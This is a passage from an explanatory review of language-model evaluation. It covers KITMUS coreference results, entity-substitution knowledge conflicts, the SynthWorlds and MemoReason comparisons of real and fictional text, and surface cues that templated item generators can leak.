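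Another possible shortcut is a shared word root. A model could connect "firefighter" with "puts out fires" without knowing anything about the job. Such an overlap exists for 45% of the real occupations, but a comparison of scores on items with and without it showed no systematic effect. The largest difference for the best model was three percentage points (95% against 92%), too little to account for its success.

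### What the models scored

Arodi and colleagues tested coreference systems, which group the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The two main systems were BERT4Coref (2019), which uses BERT, and C2F (2018), which uses the smaller ELMo. Developers usually train such systems on OntoNotes, a large general collection of texts with coreferences marked. Arodi and colleagues tested the systems after this usual training and also after training on the KITMUS items. The table shows accuracy in percent for the variant with background knowledge only in the parameters.

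| System | Training data | Two people | Three people | Four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Coref | OntoNotes | 43 | 18 | 14 |
| C2F | OntoNotes | 34 | 18 | 13 |
| Stanford neural system | OntoNotes | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Stanford statistical system | OntoNotes | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT4Coref | KITMUS | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| C2F | KITMUS | 52 | 28 | 48 |
| Random choice | – | 50 | 33 | 25 |

Without training on the suite, no system performed as well as random choice. After training on it, BERT4Coref made almost no mistakes, even though the occupations in the test items were absent from its KITMUS training data. The KITMUS paper concludes that the model can combine background knowledge from its parameters with entity-specific knowledge from the text.

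C2F got 96% to 100% of its training items right but no more than 52% of the test items. It had learned the training examples but not a method that worked for new occupations. Its scores are also hard to interpret because it did better with four people to choose from than with three.

The KITMUS paper then tests both systems on the other two variants, using only the items with four people. It also repeats the experiments with 5,000 training items instead of 2,000. Accuracy is again in percent, and random choice would score 25%.

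| Occupation | Situation | BERT4Coref, 2,000 items | BERT4Coref, 5,000 items | C2F, 2,000 items | C2F, 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, background only in the parameters | Real | 94 | 94 | 48 | 24 |
| Real, background in both places | Real | 96 | 97 | 9 | 49 |
| Real | Word-level fictional | 48 | 78 | 8 | 26 |
| Real | Character-level fictional | 25 | 27 | 18 | 25 |
| Fictional | Real | 43 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
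| Fictional | Word-level fictional | 38 | 59 | 11 | 25 |
| Fictional | Character-level fictional | 26 | 26 | 18 | 25 |

BERT4Coref did well when the background knowledge was real. When the knowledge was fictional, its accuracy fell to between 25% and 48%, although people solved these items almost without error. More training helped considerably with word-level fictional situations but hardly at all with character-level ones.

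C2F's results change so much with small changes to the experiment that they can't support a conclusion about sources of knowledge. Its score fell from 48% to 9% when the text stated the background facts. Arodi and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences distracted it, and Pömsl suggests that the job descriptions clashed with what ELMo had memorised. But with 5,000 training items, C2F scored 24% without the extra sentences and 49% with them. Removing the noise sentences also cut its score in the parameters-only variant from 48% to 24%. Arodi and colleagues write that the general trends persisted with more training data, which is true of BERT4Coref but not of C2F.

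### How a score can fall below chance

The Stanford statistical system scored only 5%, although random guessing between two people would score 50%. It can score below chance because the random baseline chooses from a list of the people in the text, while most of the systems must find the people themselves and can fail to choose one. In one fictional item reported by Pömsl, C2F left the pronoun out of every group, which counts as wrong just as choosing the wrong person would.

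A system that links the pronoun to one of the two people in 86% of the items, and picks between them at random, would score 43%, the same as BERT4Coref before training on the suite. A system that scores 43% may therefore be no worse than chance at choosing between the people, and fall below 50% only because it sometimes gives no usable answer. Conversely, a system that links the pronoun to one of the people in only half of the items, but always picks the right one, would score 50% and could be mistaken for one that guesses.

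PeTra receives two marked names and decides separately for each whether the pronoun refers to it. It failed in a different way, answering "yes" for both names nearly every time. Its accuracy was 1%, because an answer counted as correct only if it linked the pronoun to the right person and nobody else. The same answers, though useless for choosing between the names, gave PeTra an F1 score of 67%, well above the 50% baseline. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct (here a half) with the share of correct names that the system finds (here all of them).

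C2F's scores with 5,000 training items may have a similar explanation. In the fictional versions, they rose from 8–18% to 21–26%. That is roughly what would happen if the additional training had taught C2F to link the pronoun to one of the four people, but not how to tell which one.

### Does the score reveal the source of the knowledge?

The KITMUS variants differ in where the background knowledge is found, but they also differ in other ways, so a difference in scores may not come from the location of the knowledge alone.

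The variant with the facts in both places can't show which source a model used. BERT4Coref scored 96% on it and 94% when the facts were only in its parameters, so it may have ignored the added sentences, or used them and gained little because its parameters already held the facts. Later work suggests that models often rely on the text instead of their parameters. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), every model tested failed to use the knowledge in its parameters in more than 60% of science cases when relevant text was supplied. The models were more likely to use that knowledge when it was common sense, which is closer than science to the knowledge of what a judge does.

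If the text contradicted what a model learned in training, the model's answer would show which source it relied on. For example, if the text stated that judges bake bread and bakers decide court cases, a model relying on the text would choose a different person from a model relying on its training. KITMUS contains no such swapped pairs, because Arodi and colleagues wanted to study facts that complement each other. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) does include false information about a subject in its prompts, so the answer shows which source the model used. It then looks for activity inside the model associated with each source.

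The text-only variant has a different problem because its wording changes along with the knowledge source. All five fictional versions give the background knowledge in the text, yet BERT4Coref's accuracy ranges from 25% to 48% across them, or from 26% to 78% with more training. Since the source is the same in all five, the differences in accuracy must come from the wording.

Arodi and colleagues suggest that the wording could matter because of how BERT handles unfamiliar words. It splits them into shorter pieces, called subwords, and builds its representation of each word from those. The pieces of "smorbtly" mean nothing, so the result may be of little use even for recognising the same word again. This fits the finding that performance on character-level fictional situations stayed at chance with either amount of training, while performance on word-level ones improved. In the table, BERT4Coref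 did best on fictional knowledge when a real occupation had a word-level fictional situation, even though such descriptions contradict what BERT has learned about the job, which suggests that unfamiliar words were a greater obstacle than false statements.

Results from larger models give less support to the subword explanation. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) takes pronoun questions in which a single word decides the answer, replaces that word with an invented one, and adds a definition. In one example, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because they "plested" violence, where to plest is defined as to be scared of something. The best model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, scored 78.6% on one set of these questions, against 95.6% with the original words. Without the definition it scored 52%, about the level of guessing, so the invented words alone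 did not reveal the answer.

Invented words clearly lowered accuracy there too. The number of pieces the model split a word into had no clear effect, but long definitions made the questions harder. Familiar words with new meanings were slightly harder than invented ones, with an accuracy of 75.6%. PaLM therefore seems to have had more trouble with new meanings than with unfamiliar strings of letters. BERT is a much smaller model of a different type, so the subword explanation may still be right for KITMUS.

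The unfamiliar format better explains the low scores before training on the suite. BERT4Coref went from 43% to 99% on texts with two people after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). The training items contained none of the test occupations, so they can't have taught it what those jobs involve. BERT must have already had most of that knowledge, and the training must have taught the system how to handle this kind of text. The authors mention this possibility but put more weight on another, that training on OntoNotes teaches systems to exploit surface cues, which KITMUS removes. Pömsl adds that the systems may have failed to find the people in these texts. Under any of these explanations, the 43% has little to do with where the knowledge was.

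The way the answers are marked up also seems to matter. After training on the suite, GREP, another system built on BERT, scored 49% with two people, while BERT4Coref scored 99%. GREP's data format marks each person's name only once, so the mention in "Klose is an astronomer" stays unmarked. BERT4Coref's training data marks every mention, identifying the astronomer and the person at the station as the same Klose. Arodi and colleagues think this may explain the difference, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

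Language models more recent than these systems are also sensitive to the form of a test. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that they do well on standard coreference benchmarks but often fail when the evaluation conditions change slightly, in ways that wouldn't trouble a person.

It is also unclear how much reasoning the parameters-only variant requires. The words "astronomer" and "stars" appear together so often in ordinary text that a model may associate them directly. It could then pick the person whose job is most closely associated with the last sentence, without first working out which occupation the sentence describes. The check on shared word roots doesn't rule this out, because the two words don't look alike enough to give the answer away. Such an association is a kind of background knowledge, but using it is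 easier than chaining two facts. The model has no such association for "mirituer" and "ehemting smorbtly", so it has to work out the connection from a single sentence. BERT4Coref's lower scores on fictional items may therefore reflect the difficulty of chaining facts as well as the source of the facts.

KITMUS can't show whether models fail at reading the invented sentences or at chaining facts together, because it doesn't test models on one fictional fact at a time. A system that could say which job consists of ehemting smorbtly, but not who was happy to relax after doing it, would have a problem with chaining, while one that also failed the first question would have a problem reading the invented sentence. Texts with matching real and fictional versions allow a cleaner comparison of familiar and unfamiliar content, but they also need questions about single facts to distinguish these two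 problems.

### Both facts in the parameters

Pömsl later added a variant in which the text states neither fact. The people are real, and their occupations must come from the model's training. In one item, Patricia Anthony, a science-fiction author, meets three other well-known women at a dog park, where someone offers a professional opinion on writing books.

To find suitable people, Pömsl started from 3,948 candidates in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and later added others from Wikipedia. He kept only those whose occupation both BERT and ELMo could predict, which left 348. On texts with four people, BERT4Coref scored 75% on this variant, compared with 94% when the text stated the occupations. C2F scored 45%, compared with 48%.

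Pömsl concludes that background knowledge seems more useful in the model's parameters and entity-specific knowledge in the text. He also warns that the variants aren't strictly comparable, since one contains invented words and another a biased selection of famous people. Only five occupations remained in the new variant: author, actor, model, politician and painter. Each text needs four people with different occupations, so the training and test items must share most of them, which the original suite never allowed. This overlap should make the new variant easier, because a model can learn in training which descriptions go with which occupations. BERT4Coref's lower score is therefore fairly good evidence that it had trouble retrieving the people's occupations while resolving the pronoun, even though BERT could produce them when prompted directly.

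The fourth combination, with entity-specific knowledge only in the parameters and background knowledge only in the text, isn't possible with existing language models because it would need real people known in the training data for having fictional jobs.

### Later models

No one seems to have published results for current language models on KITMUS itself. All its published scores come from systems of 2020 or earlier, and the two main systems date from 2018 and 2019. The version of BERT used here has 340 million parameters, and ELMo has about 94 million. Their failures on fictional knowledge don't show that today's models would fail too.

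Invented words, at least, now cause models much less trouble. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4 among other models, reports that models can infer an invented word's meaning from the preceding text, much as people do. But the models didn't apply a restriction to invented adjectives that they follow with familiar ones.

The closest test of the KITMUS question on recent models gave results in the opposite direction from those for BERT4Coref. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked models questions that chain several facts, such as the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born. They gave the facts in the prompt under invented names, left the models to recall them from training, or did both by giving them in the prompt under the real names. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For the questions that relied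 on memory, they used only chains whose individual facts the model had answered correctly, a control that KITMUS lacks.

The three models in this comparison, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered every two-step question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall both facts. With six steps, they scored 4% to 29% from the prompt and 2% to 6% from memory, but 36% to 71% when the prompt stated the facts with the real names. Stating facts that a model already knows therefore clearly helped on long chains, but it made almost no difference to BERT4Coref, which was already close to the maximum.

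Two differences limit the comparison with KITMUS. Detkov and colleagues invented names for people and things but kept ordinary relations such as "director" and "birth year", so their test contains nothing as unfamiliar as "ehemting smorbtly". They also did not test cases where one fact is in the prompt and the other is only in the model's memory, as in KITMUS's parameters-only variant and in ordinary sentences about newly mentioned people.

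How well models chain facts still depends on how a test presents them. In a second experiment, Detkov and colleagues described a network as a list of connected points with arbitrary two-letter labels. The same three models named a direct neighbour of a given point 99% to 100% of the time, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time, although the prompt contained all the information they needed.

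Smaller models have trouble combining two facts even when the sentences are simple. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model completed a sentence about a person's birth year almost perfectly when the answer took one step. When it took two steps, through another person, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or word pieces) of training text, began to do better than guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Those models are more than twenty times the size of BERT, which makes it more likely that BERT4Coref's trouble with fictional jobs came partly from having to combine two newly stated facts.

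## Comparing real and fictional versions of the same text

BERT4Coref's low scores on KITMUS's fictional jobs could mean that the reasoning is hard or that the content is unfamiliar, and low scores on any test that uses only fictional text are ambiguous in the same way. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that even a good score on fictional text shows only that a model can reason without familiar facts, not how much the model relies on such facts when it has them.

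The remedy is to write the text twice, once with real names and once with fictional ones, and ask the same question about both. If only the names differ, both versions require the same reasoning, so any difference in scores must come from the names or from something that changed with them.

### The forerunner: changing one fact

Researchers first created contradictions between a passage and a model's training by swapping names. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) uses entity substitution, which replaces every mention of the answer in a passage, usually with another answer of the same type. For example, in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, "Germany" becomes "Taiwan". The model is then asked whom the US fought in the First World War, and its answer shows whether it followed the passage or its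 training.

Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They then calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

If a model gives the old answer 30% of the time, the new one 50% of the time and something else otherwise, the ratio of old answers to old and new answers combined is 30/80, or 37.5%. This ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. A model trained on questions about news articles gave the old answer up to 75% of the time.

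Some of this may be due to damaged passages. After a swap within the same type, human graders found the new name grammatical 84% of the time, compared with 98% for the original names, and *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems (2024)* notes that such damage can lower scores. The rest of the passage also still describes Germany. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that models detect this mismatch. In his experiments, which used a single false sentence instead of an altered passage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models followed the sentence less often if the fact was well known. These models are also much newer than those of 2021, so the comparison can't show how much the mismatch mattered.

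A system's answer also depends on how much of the text is altered. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts (2022)* reports that a system that reads many passages at once gave the original answer 67% of the time and the substitute 10% of the time when a quarter of the passages contained the substitute. It never gave the original answer when all of them did. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, adds that such conflicts are rare in the text that search systems retrieve, so synthetic datasets exaggerate their effect.

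To test whether familiarity helps a model reason, a designer has to replace all the names so that the passage no longer contradicts what the model has learned.

### Why both versions need the same questions

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced names and key phrases throughout 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the results into Chinese and back to change the wording. They used a language model to write 900 new questions about these passages, each of which takes two to four steps to answer. For comparison, they drew 900 questions about real facts from three existing datasets. The models they tested did clearly worse on the fictional material, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that scores on the existing datasets are inflated.

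But the fictional set contained different questions, which may have been harder. Suppose a model answers 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, whether the names are real or fictional. If three quarters of the real questions are easy but only a quarter of the fictional ones are, the model will score 75% on the real set and 65% on the fictional set, a ten-point gap caused entirely by difficulty.

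Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, make this criticism of CofCA and conclude that differences between the questions could explain its whole gap. They also point out that when a fictional question has no real counterpart, there is no real answer to compare a mistake with, so nobody can check whether the model was repeating something it had memorised.

### Building two parallel worlds

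SynthWorlds consists of two collections, each with 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages. Gu and colleagues built them automatically from Wikidata, where each fact links a subject to an object through a relation (for example, Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver).

The program starts from popular topics and repeatedly adds neighbouring entities. A few relations, such as "instance of", dominate Wikidata, so the program reduces their share by picking each relation with a probability proportional to n^0.4, where n is the number of available facts with that relation. For an entity with 100 facts for one relation and a single fact for another, this raises the chance of picking the rarer relation from 1% to about 14%. The program then keeps only a densely connected part, in which every entity has links to at least 19 others.

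Next, a language model invents the names. It receives each entity's type, so that a city gets a name that suits a city. If an entity's old name contains another entity's name, the model also receives that other entity's new name. Vancouver becomes Metronis, and George Vancouver, the city's namesake, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates move forward by 39 years, which preserves their order and the intervals between them. Other numbers are left out, because a mountain with an invented name and a height of 8,848 metres is still obviously Everest.

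In the last step, a language model writes the pages, starting with the fictional version. If it wrote about Austria, it might add facts about Vienna from its training data, but it has no such facts to add about an invented country. The program then marks each name in the finished page with an identifier and substitutes the real names. One real page begins with the science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg, born on 15 January 1935 in Brooklyn. The fictional version uses the same sentences to describe Yardley Raleth Quor, born on 15 January 1974 in Myrthwood.

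Two researchers compared 28 pages with the 798 facts behind them. They found no contradictions, and the pages expressed about 99% of the facts. Building the whole dataset cost $372 in language model fees.

Gu and colleagues used the pages for two tasks. The first has 1,200 questions that combine two to four facts from different pages, such as "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" In the fictional version, the same question is about Derek Veylan and the answer is Altheon Metronis. The second task is navigation, in which the model starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links in at most 30 steps.

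### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as the difference between a model's two scores:

KA = P(real) − P(fictional)

A gap of zero means the model did equally well on both versions, and a negative gap means it did better on the fictional one. For the questions, P is an F1 score based on how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one.

Without any documents, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6 on the real questions and 0.2 on the fictional ones, a gap of 21.4 points. The fictional score has to be near zero, since nobody can know where Derek Veylan was born without reading about him. The gap is therefore almost equal to the model's score from memory alone.

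Gu and colleagues then let the models search the collection, either once or repeatedly, and write out their reasoning after each search. In a final condition, they gave the models ten pages, including all the necessary ones. The table shows GPT-5-mini's scores and the gaps for all four models compared.

| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, fictional | Gap: GPT-5-mini | Gap: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gap: gpt-oss-20b | Gap: gpt-oss-120b |
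|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 19.8 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Searches alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| All necessary pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 | −10.3 | −9.2 |

One search helped with both versions, but more with the real one, so the gap widened. Much of the difference comes from the search itself. For GPT-5-mini, the five pages the search returned included 56% of the necessary pages in the real world but only 45% in the fictional one. The search system uses a language model to index the pages, and Gu and colleagues suspect that it works less well on unfamiliar material. When a page is missing, a model can also fill in a real fact from memory, but not a fictional one.

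Alternating searches with reasoning narrowed the gap between real and fictional scores. For GPT-5-mini and Gemini, this happened because the fictional scores rose sharply. The smaller gap for gpt-oss-20b was not an improvement, because both of its scores fell when the model struggled with the required format. Its real score dropped from 41.0 to 30.7 and its fictional score from 20.2 to 18.4.

When the models were given all the necessary pages, they combined facts about invented people at least as well as facts about real ones. Their greater trouble with fictional questions in the other conditions therefore came mainly from not having the right pages.

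Navigation gave a different result. When the models saw only the links on each page, GPT-5-mini reached the target in 50.8% of the real tasks and 19.8% of the fictional ones, a gap of 31.0 points. Across all six models in this task, the gap ranged from 15.4 to 31.0 points. When the models could also read the text of the pages, the gap shrank to between 9.1 and 21.7 points. GPT-5-mini's score on the real tasks barely changed, at 52.3%, but its score on the fictional ones rose to 30.6%.

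The gap persists here because a page doesn't show what lies beyond it. In the real world a model can guess from prior knowledge, but in the fictional world it has to explore. One model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area wrote that Ghent is in Belgium and therefore probably links to pages about Brussels, although none of the pages it had visited mentioned Belgium. In 48% of its real-world steps with only the links available, GPT-5-mini mentioned at least one entity that did not appear on the pages it had visited. The figure was 35% when the page text was available.

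### Turning Wikipedia pages into templates

SynthWorlds uses facts from Wikidata but none of Wikipedia's sentences. For MemoReason, by contrast, Tighidet and colleagues turned the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program and Toyota, into templates. They replaced every name, date and number with a slot and left the surrounding text unchanged.

Each template has its own rules for filling the slots. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must add up in the same way. A number followed by a plural noun must be at least two. Events must stay in order, and each new value must lie in a range around the old one, which rules out a lifespan of 800 years. The values come from a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a set of equations and limits. A language model generates the names, and a search of Wikipedia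 and the web checks that they don't already exist.

Each text has twelve questions. There are four kinds: extractive questions, whose answer is stated in the text; arithmetic questions; questions about time; and inference questions, which take other kinds of reasoning. Each kind comes in three forms:

- Variant questions have an answer that changes with the names and numbers.
- Invariant questions have the same answer in both versions. A yes-or-no question about which of two events came first would be one, because the rules preserve the order.
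- Refusal questions ask for something the text doesn't mention, so the right answer is that it cannot be determined.

With ten fictional versions of each text, there are 1,200 real and 12,000 fictional items. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the templates, rules and questions, and 15 people then checked them. They had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the work took about 200 hours, or two hours per text. An automatic pipeline like that of SynthWorlds needs far less human work, but the corrections suggest that a pipeline without people could leave many errors in texts as dense as these.

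### What nine models lost

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models and told them to use only the document. The table shows how accuracy changed from the real to the fictional version, in percentage points. The last two columns combine the arithmetic, time and inference questions.

| Model | Variant: arithmetic | Variant: time | Variant: inference | Variant: extractive | Invariant: reasoning | Refusal: reasoning |
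|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | −1.4 | −15.6 | −7.4 | −9.3 | −3.2 | −5.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | −4.0 | −3.7 | −15.7 | −6.0 | −6.0 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −4.8 | −4.8 | −11.3 | −7.0 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| Gemma-4 26B | −6.9 | −4.6 | −8.1 | −4.2 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −4.7 | −7.4 | −11.8 | −7.8 | +0.4 | −2.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −5.3 | −4.4 | −10.0 | −5.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −6.5 | −2.6 | −10.4 | −5.4 | −4.2 | +1.7 |
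| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.0 | −4.1 | −12.6 | −1.9 | +1.5 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2 | −6.7 | −9.6 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −1.9 |

On variant questions, every model did worse with fictional content in every category. For the three kinds of reasoning together, the drops ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points and were statistically significant for all nine models. The drops were largest on inference questions. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and time questions follow a few patterns that models have often encountered, whereas inference questions vary more.

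The results on extractive questions complicate the conclusion that familiarity helps with reasoning. These questions only require finding a stated fact, but six models still scored significantly lower on the fictional versions, and gpt-oss-20b lost as much as it did on the reasoning questions. Some of the loss may therefore occur while a model is locating or copying unfamiliar names, before it does any reasoning. This can't fully explain the loss for every model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost much less on extractive questions than on reasoning questions.

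On invariant questions, only OLMo-3 7B Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5 35B scored significantly lower on the fictional versions. To separate the effects of names and numbers, Tighidet and colleagues gave three models 400 invariant questions with either the names or the numbers replaced, but not both. Replacing the names lowered OLMo-3 7B Instruct's score by 3.8 points, and replacing the numbers lowered Qwen3.5 35B's by 4.5 points. Neither change had a clear effect on OLMo-3 7B Think.

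Tighidet and colleagues see only a very weak hint that refusals improve in the fictional version. On the reasoning questions, four models got better at refusing and five got worse. One might expect improvement because a model can't fill in a missing fact about an invented company from memory.

The gap over all twelve questions is smaller than the drops on variant questions because the answers to two thirds of the questions stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, went from 95.67% to 92.30%, a KA of 3.37 points. Its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, a factor of 1.78. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of only 1.37 points, but it was much less accurate on both versions.

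More reasoning didn't remove the gap in accuracy between real and fictional texts. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 points at the highest. OLMo-3 7B Think, which is trained to reason in writing before it answers, was more accurate on reasoning questions than the version without this training, but it gained 15.0 points on real texts and only 12.6 on fictional ones.

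### Models rarely repeat the real answer

The drops could come from models recalling the real answer instead of reasoning, but at least one error does not fit that explanation. One fictional passage says that Velanthor was liberated in 1938 and that the Sovereign Pact Stability Council was formed in 1949, and a question asks for the number of years between the two events. OLMo-3 7B Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. The passage closely follows Wikipedia's introduction to France, which was liberated in 1944 and adopted its current constitution in 1958, so a model that relied on memory would have answered 14.

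That was typical. When models failed a variant reasoning question, they gave the real answer in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Without the word "France" in the text, a model might have nothing to prompt it to remember French history, so Tighidet and colleagues also tested four models on texts that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

These figures rule out copying as the main source of errors, but they don't show what the main source is. A model might use real facts in an intermediate step and reach an answer that is neither the real nor the fictional one. It might also lose track of unfamiliar names more easily. Each model also correctly answered some fictional questions whose real versions it got wrong, though less often than the reverse.

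### Replacing only some of the names

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 90% of the names and numbers in each text. For six of the seven models with complete results, accuracy was lowest at 50% or 80% replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 91.88% at 80% replacement and then recovered to 92.30%. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should fall steadily and be lowest when everything is fictional.

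A half-replaced text contains false statements about real people and places, as in entity substitution, so a model has to handle contradictions as well as unfamiliar names. That would explain the dip, but the evidence is thin. The recoveries are only 0.4 to 0.9 points, and Tighidet and colleagues say that these figures establish neither statistical significance nor a cause. The steeper drop, from fully real to half-replaced text, is better supported. It also means that scores from entity substitution tests mix the effect of the contradictions with the effect of the unfamiliar names.

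### Why the two studies disagree

When given the necessary text, models did at least as well on the fictional version as on the real one in SynthWorlds, but worse on it in MemoReason. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b appear in both studies. With fictional names, they scored 10.3 and 9.2 points higher in SynthWorlds, while their accuracy was 3.1 and 3.4 points lower in MemoReason.

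The most important difference between MemoReason and SynthWorlds is probably the source of their real text. The real passages in MemoReason are Wikipedia introductions to famous subjects, which the models have very likely read many times in training. The real pages in SynthWorlds are new text, produced by swapping names into pages about a fictional world. A model reading about Toyota in MemoReason may have learned both facts about the company and the exact sentences in the passage, and replacing the names takes away both advantages. In SynthWorlds, a model can only have learned about the subject beforehand. A third version of MemoReason, with the real facts in newly written sentences, would separate the effects of familiar facts and familiar wording. If accuracy on it fell to the fictional level, the advantage would come from the wording and not from knowledge of the subject.

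SynthWorlds and MemoReason also change numbers differently. SynthWorlds shifts every date by 39 years, so the interval between two events stays the same. MemoReason draws new values, which can make a calculation harder or easier. New numbers lowered Qwen3.5 35B's performance even when the answer stayed the same. But the largest drops in MemoReason were on inference questions, which involve little calculation, so numbers probably don't explain most of the disagreement.

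The real version of SynthWorlds may also be harder than it looks. Gu and colleagues think models get distracted by what they already know. One of their questions involves "the winner of Matteucci Medal", meaning the physicist Philipp Lenard. Many physicists have won that medal, and a model that remembers the others may pursue the wrong one. In the fictional world, the only winners are those in the documents. Gu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

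Scoring could add to the effect. SynthWorlds counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, but real people and institutions often have several names. Longpre and colleagues list "Simon Peter" and "Peter the Apostle" as alternatives for Saint Peter, and a model that gives a different name from the reference loses points for a correct answer. An invented person has only the name in the text. MemoReason avoids this problem by using a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. The model agreed with a human judge on all 200 answers in a sample.

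SynthWorlds also instructed models to write out their reasoning, while MemoReason instructed them to give a one-line answer. This difference is a less likely cause, because more reasoning effort didn't close the gap for gpt-oss-20b.

### What changes along with the names

Both studies keep the sentences and questions the same, but changing the names also changes other things, including word frequency. Models have seen "Toronto" far more often than any invented city, and they may process frequent words better even when they need no facts about them. Tighidet and colleagues checked whether texts with more frequent names showed larger drops in OLMo-3 7B Think, whose training data can be searched. The correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. This is only weak evidence against an effect of frequency, because the test used one model, averaged over all the names in a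 text, and included only texts about famous subjects.

Invented names also tend to split into more pieces when a model reads them, as KITMUS's fictional jobs did for BERT. SynthWorlds has many names made of ordinary words, such as "Horizon Bay" and "The Literary Lantern", while MemoReason rejects existing first names and surnames and uses names like "Tarvien Molquesp". Models have to copy such names piece by piece, which could contribute to the losses on extractive questions, though neither study measured this effect. A version with common but reassigned names, such as an ordinary surname for each person, would remove the facts but keep the pieces familiar.

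Plausibility is harder to preserve than grammar. Because of the 39-year shift, the writer Yardley Raleth Quor receives an award in 2043, and the city of Crescendo, which replaces Mumbai, has belonged to a network "since 2058". A model may detect that these dates are in the future. MemoReason's limits on values prevent the most absurd results, but only for the relations its annotators wrote down.

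Renaming leaves some clues to the real subject. SynthWorlds keeps the names of chemical elements, so a page saying that einsteinium was named after an invented scientist would reveal that the scientist is Albert Einstein. Gu and colleagues removed such pages. They also told GPT-5-mini that the names had been changed, asked it to identify the real subject of each page, and dropped every page it guessed correctly. A stronger model might recognise some of the remaining pages. Crescendo's page still has a change of rule on 14 August, the day before India's independence, with only the year altered. MemoReason's annotators softened descriptions that point to one person, such as "the greatest sprinter", but a reader who knows French history can still recognise Velanthor. If a model does too, the fictional version is partly familiar to it, and the gap will understate how much the model gains from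 knowing the subject.

Both datasets preserve general knowledge by design. Universities still have students and wars still end, because questions about a world without such regularities would require different reasoning. The knowledge advantage gap therefore measures the value of knowing particular people, places and events. It does not measure how much a model depends on knowing what a university is, which is closer to the background knowledge that KITMUS replaced with invented jobs.

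## Finding and removing surface cues

The generator pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor paid the actor". A model can label all 5,760 of the generator's items correctly, without distinguishing passive from active sentences, by answering "non-entailment" when both sentences begin with the same noun and "entailment" otherwise. HANS avoids this problem because it also pairs active sentences with the nouns swapped, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where this rule gives the wrong answer.

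Reading the items doesn't reveal such a cue, because each one looks fine on its own. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that people judge examples one at a time, while a model can pick up patterns that exist only across the whole dataset.

### How a generator gives answers away

Unequal slot pools are an easy mistake to make. Suppose a designer of pronoun items lists ten occupations for the person the pronoun refers to and thirty for the other person, and "judge" is in both lists. A judge is then the right answer in one item out of ten and the wrong answer in one out of thirty, so a model that chooses the judge whenever there is one will be right about 75% of the time. An occupation only in the longer list is always the wrong answer.

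Fixed order is worse. If the template always introduces the right person first, a model can score 100% without reading the rest.

The fixed words in a template can also reveal the answer when a phrase occurs with only one label or one kind of answer. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models on templated sentences about invented objects. In one part of the data, objects with the same name shared a shape, and in the other they shared a texture. On texture items, the models chose the right word 98% to 100% of the time when the test included the sentence frame from training, but only 14% to 24% of the time when it included the noun alone. Guessing would give 50%. The models had apparently learned which frame goes with which kind of word, rather than which noun goes with which texture, though a general preference for shape words could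 also explain the low scores.

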